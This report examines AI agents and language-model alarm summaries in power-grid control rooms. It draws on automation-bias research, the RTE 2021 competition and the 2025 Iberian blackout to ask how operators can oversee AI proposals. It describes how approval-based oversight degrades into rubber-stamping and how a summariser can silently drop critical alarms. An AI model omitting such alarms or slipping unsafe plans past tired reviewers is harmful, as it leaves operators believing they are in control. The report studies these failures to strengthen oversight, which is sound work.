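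### Rule-based alarm processors

An alarm processor replaces a group of messages with a diagnosis. Girouard's program, GESTAL, contains a model of the grid's protection and alarm systems. As messages arrive, one set of rules links them into graphs of causes and effects, and another turns the graphs into a short statement of what failed and which protection operated. A program with this kind of model can also use missing messages as evidence. If the protection should have opened three breakers but the program has received only two opening messages, the third breaker may have failed to open.

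*An expert system for fault diagnosis integrated in existing SCADA systems* describes a system that Hydro-Québec later developed for its nine regional control centres. The system analyses the messages continuously and gives the origin and consequences of each fault. *Alarm processing and fault diagnosis using knowledge based systems* describes APEX and RESPONDD, two programs that engineers built at the University of Strathclyde. Condensing alarms with software is therefore an old idea, and a language model needs to be compared with these programs as well as with the raw alarm list.

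An alarm processor removes the individual messages from the operator's main view, along with their order and timing. Because it applies explicit rules, it can list the messages behind each diagnosis for an operator who doubts it to open. It can still be wrong. For example, it can't distinguish a breaker that opened while its communications link was down from one that stuck. Somebody also has to update its model of the grid whenever the grid changes. A simpler design compares incoming alarms with a library of stored sequences and doesn't need the detailed model, but Girouard considers it impractical for a grid with tens of thousands of alarm points. With any design, messages that fit no diagnosis should stay on the screen.

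### Language-model summaries

A language model doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of alarms, and it can also use weather forecasts and written procedures. The US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which built eGridGPT, also developed SEA-IT, the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, says the tool should help with floods such as 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Its model runs on the grid company's own premises (Choi, 2026, *Control Room of the Future*).

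In Kroposki's example, an operator notices a disturbance and asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool's agents query an alarm database and call other programs. They report that lines at many substations are down and that no measurements are coming in, and ask whether to restart the communications link. Next they report overloaded lines and offer to rerun the power-flow study, then report falling frequency and offer to redispatch generation. The operator answers yes or no each time. Finally, the tool warns that the grid may be heading for the first level of energy emergency, explains why, and brings up the NERC procedure.

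The yes-or-no questions look alike, but rerunning a study changes nothing on the grid, while redispatch changes the output of power stations. An operator who has just approved two harmless requests may well give the third no more thought, so a request that affects the grid should look different and take more than one keystroke. If no measurements are coming in, the lines may be healthy, so the agent's first report should present their loss as one of two possibilities.

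An engineer can read a suppression rule and know beforehand which alarms it will hide. A language model has no such rule, and it may omit different alarms if asked to summarize the same list again. The design therefore has to let operators recover omitted alarms. Each sentence of the summary could include the identification numbers of the alarms it is based on, and a conventional program could check those numbers against the full list. The operator would see "300 alarms received, 271 covered, 29 not mentioned" and could open the 29 with one click. This check prevents alarms from being omitted unnoticed, but it can't establish that a sentence describes its alarms correctly.

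Neither Kroposki nor Choi gives figures for how often SEA-IT misreads or omits an alarm. Choi lists obstacles to using AI on the grid, including operating data that companies keep confidential and extreme events unlike anything in a model's training data. Severe alarm floods tend to occur during such events.

### How a 99% summary can fail

A summary that covers 297 of 300 alarms scores 99% for coverage, but the three it leaves out may be the only ones the operator needed.

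The alarms that an AI summary omits are unlikely to be random. Suppose a storm trips several lines in the north, causing 297 of 300 alarms. The other three report a failing cooling system on a transformer in the south, its rising temperature, and the loss of the line that would take over its load. A model trained to write a coherent paragraph could easily leave these three out as noise because they don't fit the main story. If it dropped three of the 300 alarms at random, the chance of losing exactly these three would be about one in 4.5 million, and the chance of losing at least one of them would be about 3%.

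A summary can also include an alarm but leave out how serious it is. "Low voltage at 40 substations in the north" accounts for 40 alarms, but the operator would not learn from it that 39 of the voltages are slightly low and one is close to collapse.

The share of alarms covered is therefore a poor measure of quality. A summary that leaves out 150 return-to-normal messages may be excellent even if it covers only 50% of the alarms. A better test is to replay recorded floods, have experienced operators mark the alarms that mattered, and count the floods in which the summary left out at least one of them. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1% of floods, a company needs about 300 floods without a miss. The FirstEnergy desk, in flood a quarter of the time, would have plenty of recordings, but few would involve a real emergency.

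A summary should be judged against how operators perform without one, which is far from perfect. In the two-second example, an operator with only the raw list reads a fifth of it while the flood lasts. According to HSE's *Control systems*, safety engineers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even with a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might improve to one in a hundred. A summary that omits a vital alarm in 1% of floods could still be a large improvement, provided that operators keep using the full list as well.

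### Alarms from the agent itself

An agent that watches the grid will also raise alarms, about a worsening trend, a plan that needs approval or a problem it can't solve. Operators have to divide their attention between these and the equipment alarms. If the limit is ten alarms in ten minutes and an agent raises four, operators can handle only six from the equipment. An agent that comments on each new development during an alarm flood makes the flood worse.

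Like any other alarm, an agent's alarm should require a response, and it should include what the operator needs to do and by when. "Southern voltage will reach its limit in about 25 minutes, and I have found no switching that prevents it" is an alarm, while "Voltage trending down in the south" belongs on a status display. The company should count the agent's alarms in its alarm statistics and let operators shelve them one type at a time, because operators who can only silence them all at once will eventually do so.

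An agent also has to determine when to interrupt the operator. An agent that requests help with every difficulty saves the operator little work, but if it waits until it has no options left, the operator has to take over a failing grid with no time to study it.

### A budget for attention

RTE and its partners held a competition to test this judgement in the summer of 2021, with 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Each agent ran a simulated grid autonomously through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-node test case. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A week ended early if any customers lost supply.

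An agent that had low confidence in its own actions could send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one point from an attention budget, which refilled at 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three. With a full budget, an agent could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

When an agent lost the grid, only an alarm sent between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand counted. The designers considered 35 minutes ideal, because it would give an operator time to make a study. The score for a valid alarm was

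*S* = 100 × (1 − ((*L* − 35) ÷ 25)²) × *F*,

where *L* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and *F* is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but the scores they list fit only with it.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area earned 56 points. A week without a failure earned 100, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

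The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave valid warning of five of its eight failures, and the runner-up of four. Most of the other warnings came only ten minutes before the failure, too late to count, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In one week the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and had no alarm budget left for another. The listed scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, whereas random guessing among the three areas would have got three right on average.

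Of the two, the winner sent fewer alarms, 0.63 a day against 0.78. It searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would clear an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. At that rate it would still have sent about 80 alarms in the roughly 130 days it ran the grid, though it lost the grid only eight times. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since the agent may have got out of real danger by itself, but an operator would have dropped other work for every one of them.

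Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. They tried it with two agents over 24 simulated months, and neither agent completed any of the months. The rule gave valid warning of 14 failures for an agent that did nothing, but only 10 for one that actively fixed overloads. Adding a simulation of likely line losses raised these figures to 21 and 13. The active agent solved the obvious problems, so its remaining failures were harder to predict. Improving an agent may therefore make warnings of its failures less reliable, even as the agent fails less often.

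No operators took part in the competition, so the results can't show whether 35 minutes would have been enough for someone to answer the alarms, take over and save the grid. The agents also received complete and correct data, unlike MISO's tools in 2003. The attention budget depended only on how often the agent had already asked for an operator's attention. In a control room, equipment alarms and telephone calls also take up attention, mostly when an agent is likely to need help. A realistic budget would therefore shrink as the alarm rate rose, leaving the agent with the fewest chances to call for a person at those times.

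## What happens when an operator approves an AI recommendation

In approval mode, an operator can often approve or reject an agent's proposal with a single keystroke, so the operator may hold the final decision in name only. How well approval protects the grid depends on how often operators catch bad proposals. Psychologists have studied this kind of review for decades, but very few of their experiments have involved grid operators.

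### The steps inside one approval

The agent's plan for the Seattle–Renton overload would divert 120 megawatts onto a neighbouring company's line that is already heavily loaded. To stop it, the operator has to notice the proposal, form a view of the problem, compare the plan with that view, question anything that doesn't fit, and refuse to release it. The operator is then responsible for clearing the overload another way and checking whether that works.

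Operators can miss a proposal while they are dealing with equipment alarms and telephone calls. After thirty harmless proposals, an operator may clear the next one without examining it. A proposal also directs the operator's attention to the problem the agent found, which makes it harder to notice one that the agent missed.

Operators currently form their own view of a problem while solving it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes grid engineers as exploring solutions by hand and verifying them in simulations. This understanding takes time to build. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, notes that operators mostly keep in mind predictions and decisions they have already worked out, with little raw data. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a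 feel for the process. An operator who opens a finished plan without that preparation will tend to see the overload as the agent presents it, without the neighbour's line.

Operators can't compare a recommended plan with their own view if they haven't formed one or can't easily read the plan. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which the recommender identified grid locations by bus number. Operators know these locations by substation name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before judging it.

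Researchers have thought most about the query step. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a design in which the operator sees each recommendation with its predicted effect and the model's confidence. The operator can accept it, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for a different action, either with an exploration agent or by running power-flow calculations. The calculations are a better test of the Seattle plan than an explanation, because an agent that overlooked the neighbour's line will probably leave it out of the explanation too.

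Approving a plan takes much less effort than refusing one, because approval clears the overload from the screen. An operator who refuses has to find another remedy while the overload remains, and perhaps justify the delay. People also make mistakes at this point. In one scenario of the pilot, the participant found a solution that worked in the study program, but left out one of its switching steps on the console that stood in for the live grid, confident that the rest would be enough. Some limits were still violated.

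Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied accountability among pilots in a simulated airline-type cockpit. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance, and a company rule that the operator answers for every release resembles that instruction. But pilots who themselves felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. An operator who sincerely recalls checking the neighbour's line may therefore be wrong, and an interview after an incident is weak evidence of what the operator looked at.

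### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore need alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the automation's decisions is even harder, and Bainbridge calls it an impossible task. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether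 its output seems acceptable.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves the plant smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the job by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

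The paper is based on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and part of its argument is too strong for the grid. An operator can test a switching plan without following the agent's reasoning, because a conventional program can calculate the plan's effects. The argument applies better to judgements that the program doesn't cover, such as whether the agent worked on the right problem or whether its model of the neighbouring network was good enough.

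### Losing track under automation

Experiments support Bainbridge's account of taking over from automation. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept while the system was working, and Endsley and Kiris linked it to a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

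*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. This matters for approval mode, where the agent fills in the breaker commands. Operators might stay better prepared for a failure if the agent drafted the plan but they entered the commands themselves, although this would save less time.

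A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An agent in advice mode does this when it recommends a remedy for overloaded lines rather than just listing them, even if the operator carries out every step. A grid company therefore cannot assume that denying the agent access to the breakers avoids the problem.

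### Omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, as an operator would by releasing the Seattle plan. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't point it out, such as a failing transformer that the agent never mentioned. An approval button doesn't protect against errors of omission, because the operator has no proposal to reject.

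*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Both groups had instruments that showed the true state of the aircraft, but students without the computer outperformed those with it.

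People may still do better with an aid than without one. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research, found that an aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Experiments include many more automation failures than would be acceptable in a working control room, so the balance of gains and losses could be quite different in practice. Suppose an aid adds two correct responses per hundred cases when it is right and removes forty per hundred when it is wrong. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, the ratio of gains to losses is 199 × 2 to 40, or about ten to one. The aid would then be worth having unless a typical error it caused did more than ten times the harm of one it prevented, which is quite possible with high-voltage switching.

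People can follow wrong advice for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* identifies incomplete checking, dismissing contrary evidence, and looking at evidence without taking it in. A screen that forces the operator to open the neighbouring grid's power flows would help with incomplete checking, but not if the operator opens the page and doesn't notice the overloaded line. Software that records which pages operators open would also count that operator as having checked.

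### Studies with grid operators

Two studies come closest to testing people on the grid task. They had nine participants in total, and neither measured how often a working operator approves a wrong AI recommendation.

Wenskovitch and colleagues ran their pilot in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A neural network called ACAT recommended ways to clear problems found by contingency analysis on a standard 118-node test grid. ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. The only participant worked through seven scenarios with and without the tool over three part-days. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which appears to describe the same pilot, identifies the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several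 utilities.

The engineer was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. Excluding one scenario the engineer solved from memory, the average time was 544 seconds with the tool and 467 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineer said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it. ACAT often recommended cutting off customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort, and the engineer solved every scenario without doing so. On a five-point scale, the engineer's trust in ACAT averaged about 2 in most scenarios, compared with just over 3 for the written procedures.

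The engineer often disregarded the tool, which is the opposite of automation bias but also had a downside. In one medium-difficulty scenario, the engineer's solution with ACAT scored only half as much on a measure of how far it disturbed the grid. It also took almost twice as long, partly because the engineer ran extra checks. The study had only one participant and repeated scenarios, so practice could explain much of this.

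The other study comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. All eight completed 11 small tasks in the control room, and four of the operators did so without any help or questions. Trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100 across the eight operators.

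Three of the eight then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They first looked at the congestion expected if nobody acted, before adding the tool's strategies to the table. They had therefore formed a view of the problem before seeing any solution, which makes a real comparison possible. They sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing that shows exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time, but an error in the switching might be visible only in that drawing.

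All three participants rated their workload at zero, so the tasks were almost certainly less demanding than a busy afternoon. The study shows that operators can use GridOptions and like it. None of the tests included poor advice, so the study doesn't show whether operators would catch the tool's mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues suggest including it as a next step.

AI4REALNET has prepared for larger trials. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, describes a test framework with 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and ways to measure operators' workload and trust. CORDIS's list for the project, *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, has 17 publications, and only TenneT's appears to report an experiment with grid operators. The project doesn't appear to have published any such experiment in 2026.

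### Do experts resist bad advice?

Students flying a simulated aircraft have little knowledge with which to check a computer's recommendation, so their results may exaggerate the danger of automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to help make decisions. Some found automation bias and others found little or none. Findings differed even among studies in which the AI gave domain experts a single answer to accept or reject. According to the review, experts can often decide from the raw data, as a doctor may choose a treatment by reading the patient's results, and so depend less on the AI's explanation of each case.

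Grid operators have shown the same independence. The engineer in the ACAT pilot kept to the manual, and Swissgrid's operators hardly used its balancing advice until the company automated the decision. In both cases, people had their own way of doing a familiar job. The engineer also had good reason to doubt ACAT, because it kept proposing something no operator would do. An agent that is right 199 times in 200 gives operators far fewer such reasons for doubt. Most evidence of expert resistance comes from new or mediocre tools, whereas a grid company would use approval mode with a good one.

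Experts can make mistakes when using automated aids, even in their real job. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists of all experience levels read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them a wrong suggestion. In one study, Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced pilots.

Expertise is also likely to help least in a rare emergency. Operators who work by recognising patterns from past events have little to go on if nobody on the desk has seen a similar one. They may then have no other plan to compare with the agent's. The agent is also more likely to be wrong, since its training data probably contain few similar events. In the hardest scenario of the pilot, the contingency analysis could not reach a solution, so the engineer had only the manual and ACAT to work with. The engineer's heartbeat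 showed signs of high mental workload while they used the tool.

During a long quiet shift, an operator who knows how to judge a plan may not be paying enough attention to do it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention applies to experts as well. Nobody appears to have tested whether grid operators catch an agent's rare errors over a whole quiet shift, and a ten-minute scenario with an observer in the room cannot replace such a test.

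### One wrong action every 17 shifts

Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals a shift, one proposal in 200 is wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the wrong ones. The expected number of wrong actions released per shift is

40 × (1 ÷ 200) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.06,

or about one every 17 shifts. At a desk with two 12-hour shifts a day, that is roughly 44 a year. Most would do no visible harm, because a switching mistake often matters only when the next line fails. These figures are invented, but they show which improvements matter most.

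| Assumptions | Wrong actions per shift | Shifts between them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 proposals, 1 in 200 wrong, 70% caught | 0.06 | 17 |
| Operator catches 90% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Operator catches 40% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 80 proposals a shift | 0.12 | 8 |
| 1 in 2,000 wrong | 0.006 | 167 |
| 1 in 2,000 wrong and operator catches 20% | 0.016 | 63 |

The rows show the numbers as independent, but in practice each affects the others. Doubling the number of proposals halves the time for reading each one, so the catch rate would probably fall. Operators also get less practice at finding errors when the agent makes fewer of them. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, a wrong one turns up about every five shifts. At one in 2,000, it's about every 50. If the catch rate then falls from 70% to 20%, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors causes about a quarter as many wrong actions. That is still a clear improvement,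 but the company would be wrong to assume that its operators still catch 70% of errors.

Averages also understate the risk during a storm, when the grid is least able to withstand wrong actions. In a storm shift, the agent might make 120 proposals and get one in 50 wrong, and a hurried operator might catch 40% of the errors. The expected number of wrong actions in that shift is 120 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.44, as many as in 24 ordinary shifts.

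Operators also refuse some sound proposals. If they refuse 2% of them, they would make about 0.8 mistaken refusals a shift, compared with 0.14 correct ones, so about six in seven refusals would be mistakes. An operator who learns this from the morning review has a strong reason to refuse less often, and will then catch fewer wrong proposals.

### When accuracy hides the problem

A reviewer can become more accurate overall while letting more dangerous errors through. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, explains how. It separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart, *d*′, from the criterion, *c*, which measures how much evidence they need before saying yes:

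*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

When an operator checks for bad proposals, *H* is the share of wrong proposals the operator refuses, and *F* is the share of sound proposals the operator refuses. *Z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. With *H* = 70% and *F* = 2%, *d*′ is 2.58 and *c* is 0.76.

Suppose the operator becomes more willing to accept the agent's proposals, so that *c* rises by 0.34 while *d*′ stays the same. The operator then refuses only 0.8% of sound proposals but catches only 57% of wrong ones. Total mistakes fall by half, from about 0.86 to 0.42 a shift, so a manager who looked only at the share of correct decisions would see an improvement. But a wrong action gets through every 12 shifts instead of every 17.

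*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment with 290 people in Britain, in which the largest shift was 0.34. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme linked some of them. Simulated AI help, based on answers from GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. One group had no help. Three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with explanations and signs of uncertainty, or with a way to explore other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

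Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present. Their criterion, which measures how much evidence they needed, fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.21 with alternatives to explore, and by 0.34 with explanations and uncertainty. The group without recommendations showed no significant change. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion moved just as much.

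The result may apply to grid operators, but the experiment used word puzzles, members of the public, and an AI that was wrong far more often than a grid company would accept. Unaided participants were also very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16, where zero is neutral. The recommendations moved people closer to neutral, which is a bias only if their original caution was right. On the grid, caution about releasing a plan usually is right, because a wrong release can do much more harm than a short delay.

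### Raising the catch rate

Asking operators to decide before they see the agent's proposal protects their independent judgment. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that interfaces that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, although people liked them least. The main obstacle is time. The engineer in the ACAT pilot needed about eight minutes to solve a scenario unaided, so doing that for 40 proposals would take more than five hours of a shift. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help worsened performance because operators still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A company could reserve this method for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect a neighbour, such as the Seattle plan.

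GridOptions gives operators several options to compare instead of a single recommendation. Its users like it, but no published test shows that they catch more errors with it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, exploring alternatives alongside a recommendation didn't remove the shift in the criterion. Leaving out the single recommendation, as GridOptions does, may work better. If every option relies on the same wrong line status, though, the operator will be choosing among equally bad plans.

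The evidence that operators benefit from seeing an agent's stated uncertainty is weaker. It can help only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and the agents in RTE's 2021 competition often failed to give useful warning before the grid failed. Marking a plan "95% confident" also doesn't show the operator that the calculation left out the neighbour's line. A list of what the agent did not test would be more useful.

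Explanations have the most mixed record. Ziadeh and Knoche found that explanations increased people's confidence in some studies and raised doubts in others. Showing evidence against a recommendation made people consider it longer in some studies and only added to their mental workload in others. Overloaded users may either accept everything or stop using the tool. Benk and Miller found the largest shift in the group that got explanations, but that group also saw signs of uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The ACAT engineer lacked plain facts, because the tool proposed cutting off load without giving the associated reactive power, which an operator needs to judge the proposal.

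Trainers can also slip wrong proposals into simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than experiencing reliable operation does, which suggests that practice with errors could keep operators alert. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a computer fail more often at work, because operators would stop trusting it, but a simulator avoids most of that risk. If operators catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be between about 57% and 83%. The rate will probably be lower on the real grid, where nobody has told operators to expect errors.

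Good evidence that unused skills fade supports regular manual practice, but no published trial appears to have compared grid operators who get such practice with those who don't. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Classroom teaching alone is not enough, because people forget what they have not used. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

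One practical arrangement would give operators practice and have them decide before seeing the agent's answer. For one hour of a 12-hour shift, the software would hide each of the agent's proposals until the operator had worked out a remedy. This would cover three or four of the shift's 40 proposals and take a little under half an hour at the pilot's pace. The company would also learn how often its operators and its agent disagree when neither has seen the other's answer. The supervisor should be able to cancel the hour if the grid is in trouble.

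### Four conditions on a night shift

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if four conditions hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as causal power (being able to intervene), epistemic access (knowing enough to recognise a risk), self-control (being in a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

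Grid control rooms typically have three to five dispatchers on a shift, according to a webinar from NASPI (2021), a North American group that promotes better grid measurements. Suppose the Seattle plan arrives at 03:40, when three are on duty. One is on the phone to a field crew, and another is preparing the morning's outages. The third has had nothing to do for two hours except release eleven routine proposals, all of them sound.

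An operator reviewing an AI plan to relieve an overload has the power to intervene if refusing the plan is a real choice. Refusing it leaves the overload in place, so the operator also needs another remedy and the authority to order it without first calling a manager. If the only person who can arrange redispatch is busy on the telephone, the operator has less power than the screen suggests. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

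The operator lacks the knowledge to judge the plan if it shows only the company's own lines. The operator may know from experience that the neighbouring company's route is often heavily loaded, but needs the present flow, and at 03:40 the quickest way to get it may be to phone the neighbour. The proposal should therefore list every line whose flow will change noticeably, including lines for which the agent has no current loading data. After two quiet hours, the operator also needs a few minutes to work out the current state of the grid, and may not have that time if the overload is urgent.

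Self-control means that operators are in charge of their own actions, and Faas and colleagues give fatigue as an example of what can undermine it. Training and certification don't keep a tired operator alert. The company can rotate operators between desks, limit the number of routine proposals each person handles, or have a colleague review any plan that affects a neighbouring grid. If two people each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. A colleague who can see the first person's approval is unlikely to judge the plan independently, so the software should hide the first decision until both have answered.

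Operators may not intend to oversee an AI in the way their role requires, because the job they chose may have changed into one they wouldn't have chosen. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of domain experts oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check where the AI was likely to be weak and settle borderline cases. Bainbridge describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Doing so disobeyed instructions, but it also kept up the skills the operators would need if the automation failed.

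## When there is no time for a person to decide

An operator needs minutes to work out a remedy before seeing the agent's plan, or to have a colleague review the plan. Many grid decisions allow less time than that, and some are over before a person could notice them. In those cases people can oversee an AI agent only by deciding beforehand what it may do.

### How long each decision allows

An operator has less time than the clock suggests, because noticing a problem and carrying out the remedy both use some of it:

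time to decide = time until harm − time to notice − time for the remedy to work.

Suppose an overloaded transformer will trip in 12 minutes. If the operator notices after two minutes and a power station needs seven to change its output, three minutes remain for the decision.

| Time until harm | Typical decision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Isolating a short circuit | Set the rules beforehand |
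| Seconds | Stopping a sudden fall in frequency or rise in voltage | Set the rules beforehand |
| One to ten minutes | Cutting off customers as frequency sinks, relieving a severe overload | Start a prepared plan, or veto an action if already watching |
| Ten minutes to an hour | Restoring N-1 security, relieving a mild overload | Approve or reject a proposal |
| Hours to months | Planning outages and the next day's generation | Compare alternatives, order more studies and decide |

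The same kind of problem can belong in several rows. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* explains that operators usually cut off customers themselves when frequency or voltage declines slowly, but relays do it when the decline is fast. The Californian operators had less than a minute to deal with an overload in 2011, while a line slightly above its normal rating may be safe for hours. A company therefore has to base an agent's authority on how quickly each case is developing as well as on the type of decision.

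Companies can gain time by acting earlier. Keeping an extra power station running overnight costs money, but it may give operators several more minutes to decide the next day.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, along with a small area of France. According to Bialek (2026), the blackout affected 55 million people and was Europe's largest since Italy's in 2003. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, identifies several interacting causes and describes it as Europe's first blackout involving excessively high voltage.

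Lightly loaded lines supply more reactive power than they consume, which raises the voltage. Grid companies can absorb the surplus with shunt reactors, large coils connected to the grid, or reduce it by disconnecting some lines. Power stations can also absorb it, but Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed an amount tied to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than expected under the rules.

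Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* dates the two main episodes to 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22. Operators at RTE and at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, followed an agreed procedure, which included cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside the country. The swings died down, but the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose, though it was still within its permitted range.

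Voltage had also dipped during the swings, and operators had disconnected reactors to keep it from falling too far. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. The remaining 42% could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect it by hand and did not have time.

Voltage began climbing at many substations at 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Another 727 megawatts tripped near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in five provinces over the next two seconds. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada trip, the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. An operator who responded to the first rise in voltage would have had 57 seconds before the Granada trip.

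Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for shortages of generation, when cutting off customers helps restore the balance between supply and demand. When voltage is already too high, cutting off customers further reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage even more.

People had much more time for some of the decisions that mattered. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of the year. Recordings show that operators knew the south was short of such units and cited the market's price order as an obstacle to starting more. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in who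 is blamed. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica denies having failed.

EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. Contingency analysis runs only every few minutes, so its latest results may be out of date after a burst of switching like this. An agent that switched even faster would make this problem worse unless it waited for new results.

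### What the reactor advice supports

Power Magazine reports that the expert panel advised grid companies to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit describes the advice more cautiously, saying that companies should analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. The recommendations are voluntary.

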